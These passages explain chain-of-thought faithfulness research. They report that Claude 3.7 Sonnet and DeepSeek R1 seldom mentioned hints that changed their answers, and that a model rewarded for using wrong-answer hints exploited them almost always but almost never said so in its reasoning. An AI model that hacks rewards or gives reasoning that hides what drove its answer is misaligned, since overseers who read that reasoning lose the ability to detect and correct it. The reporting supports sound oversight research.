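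Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. Unfaithful explanations were longer on average than faithful ones, so readers could not assume that a more detailed account was more complete. Both models are now old, and the rates may be quite different for current ones. The result still shows that a model can produce a fluent, step-by-step account that leaves out what changed its answer.

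This is the same method as setting the drone planner's wind input to calm, and it too can reveal only the causes that a tester thinks to vary.

The test may also be harder on language models than some real tasks are. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but it may need its written steps to complete a long calculation. In that case the steps affect the answer, which a tester can check by changing one step and seeing whether the answer changes.

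The Anthropic team also trained a model on questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, and rewarded it for giving those answers. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99 per cent of the questions, but in five of the six settings it mentioned them in its written reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time. A developer who monitored only that reasoning would have missed nearly all of this behaviour, despite being able to read the reasoning in full.
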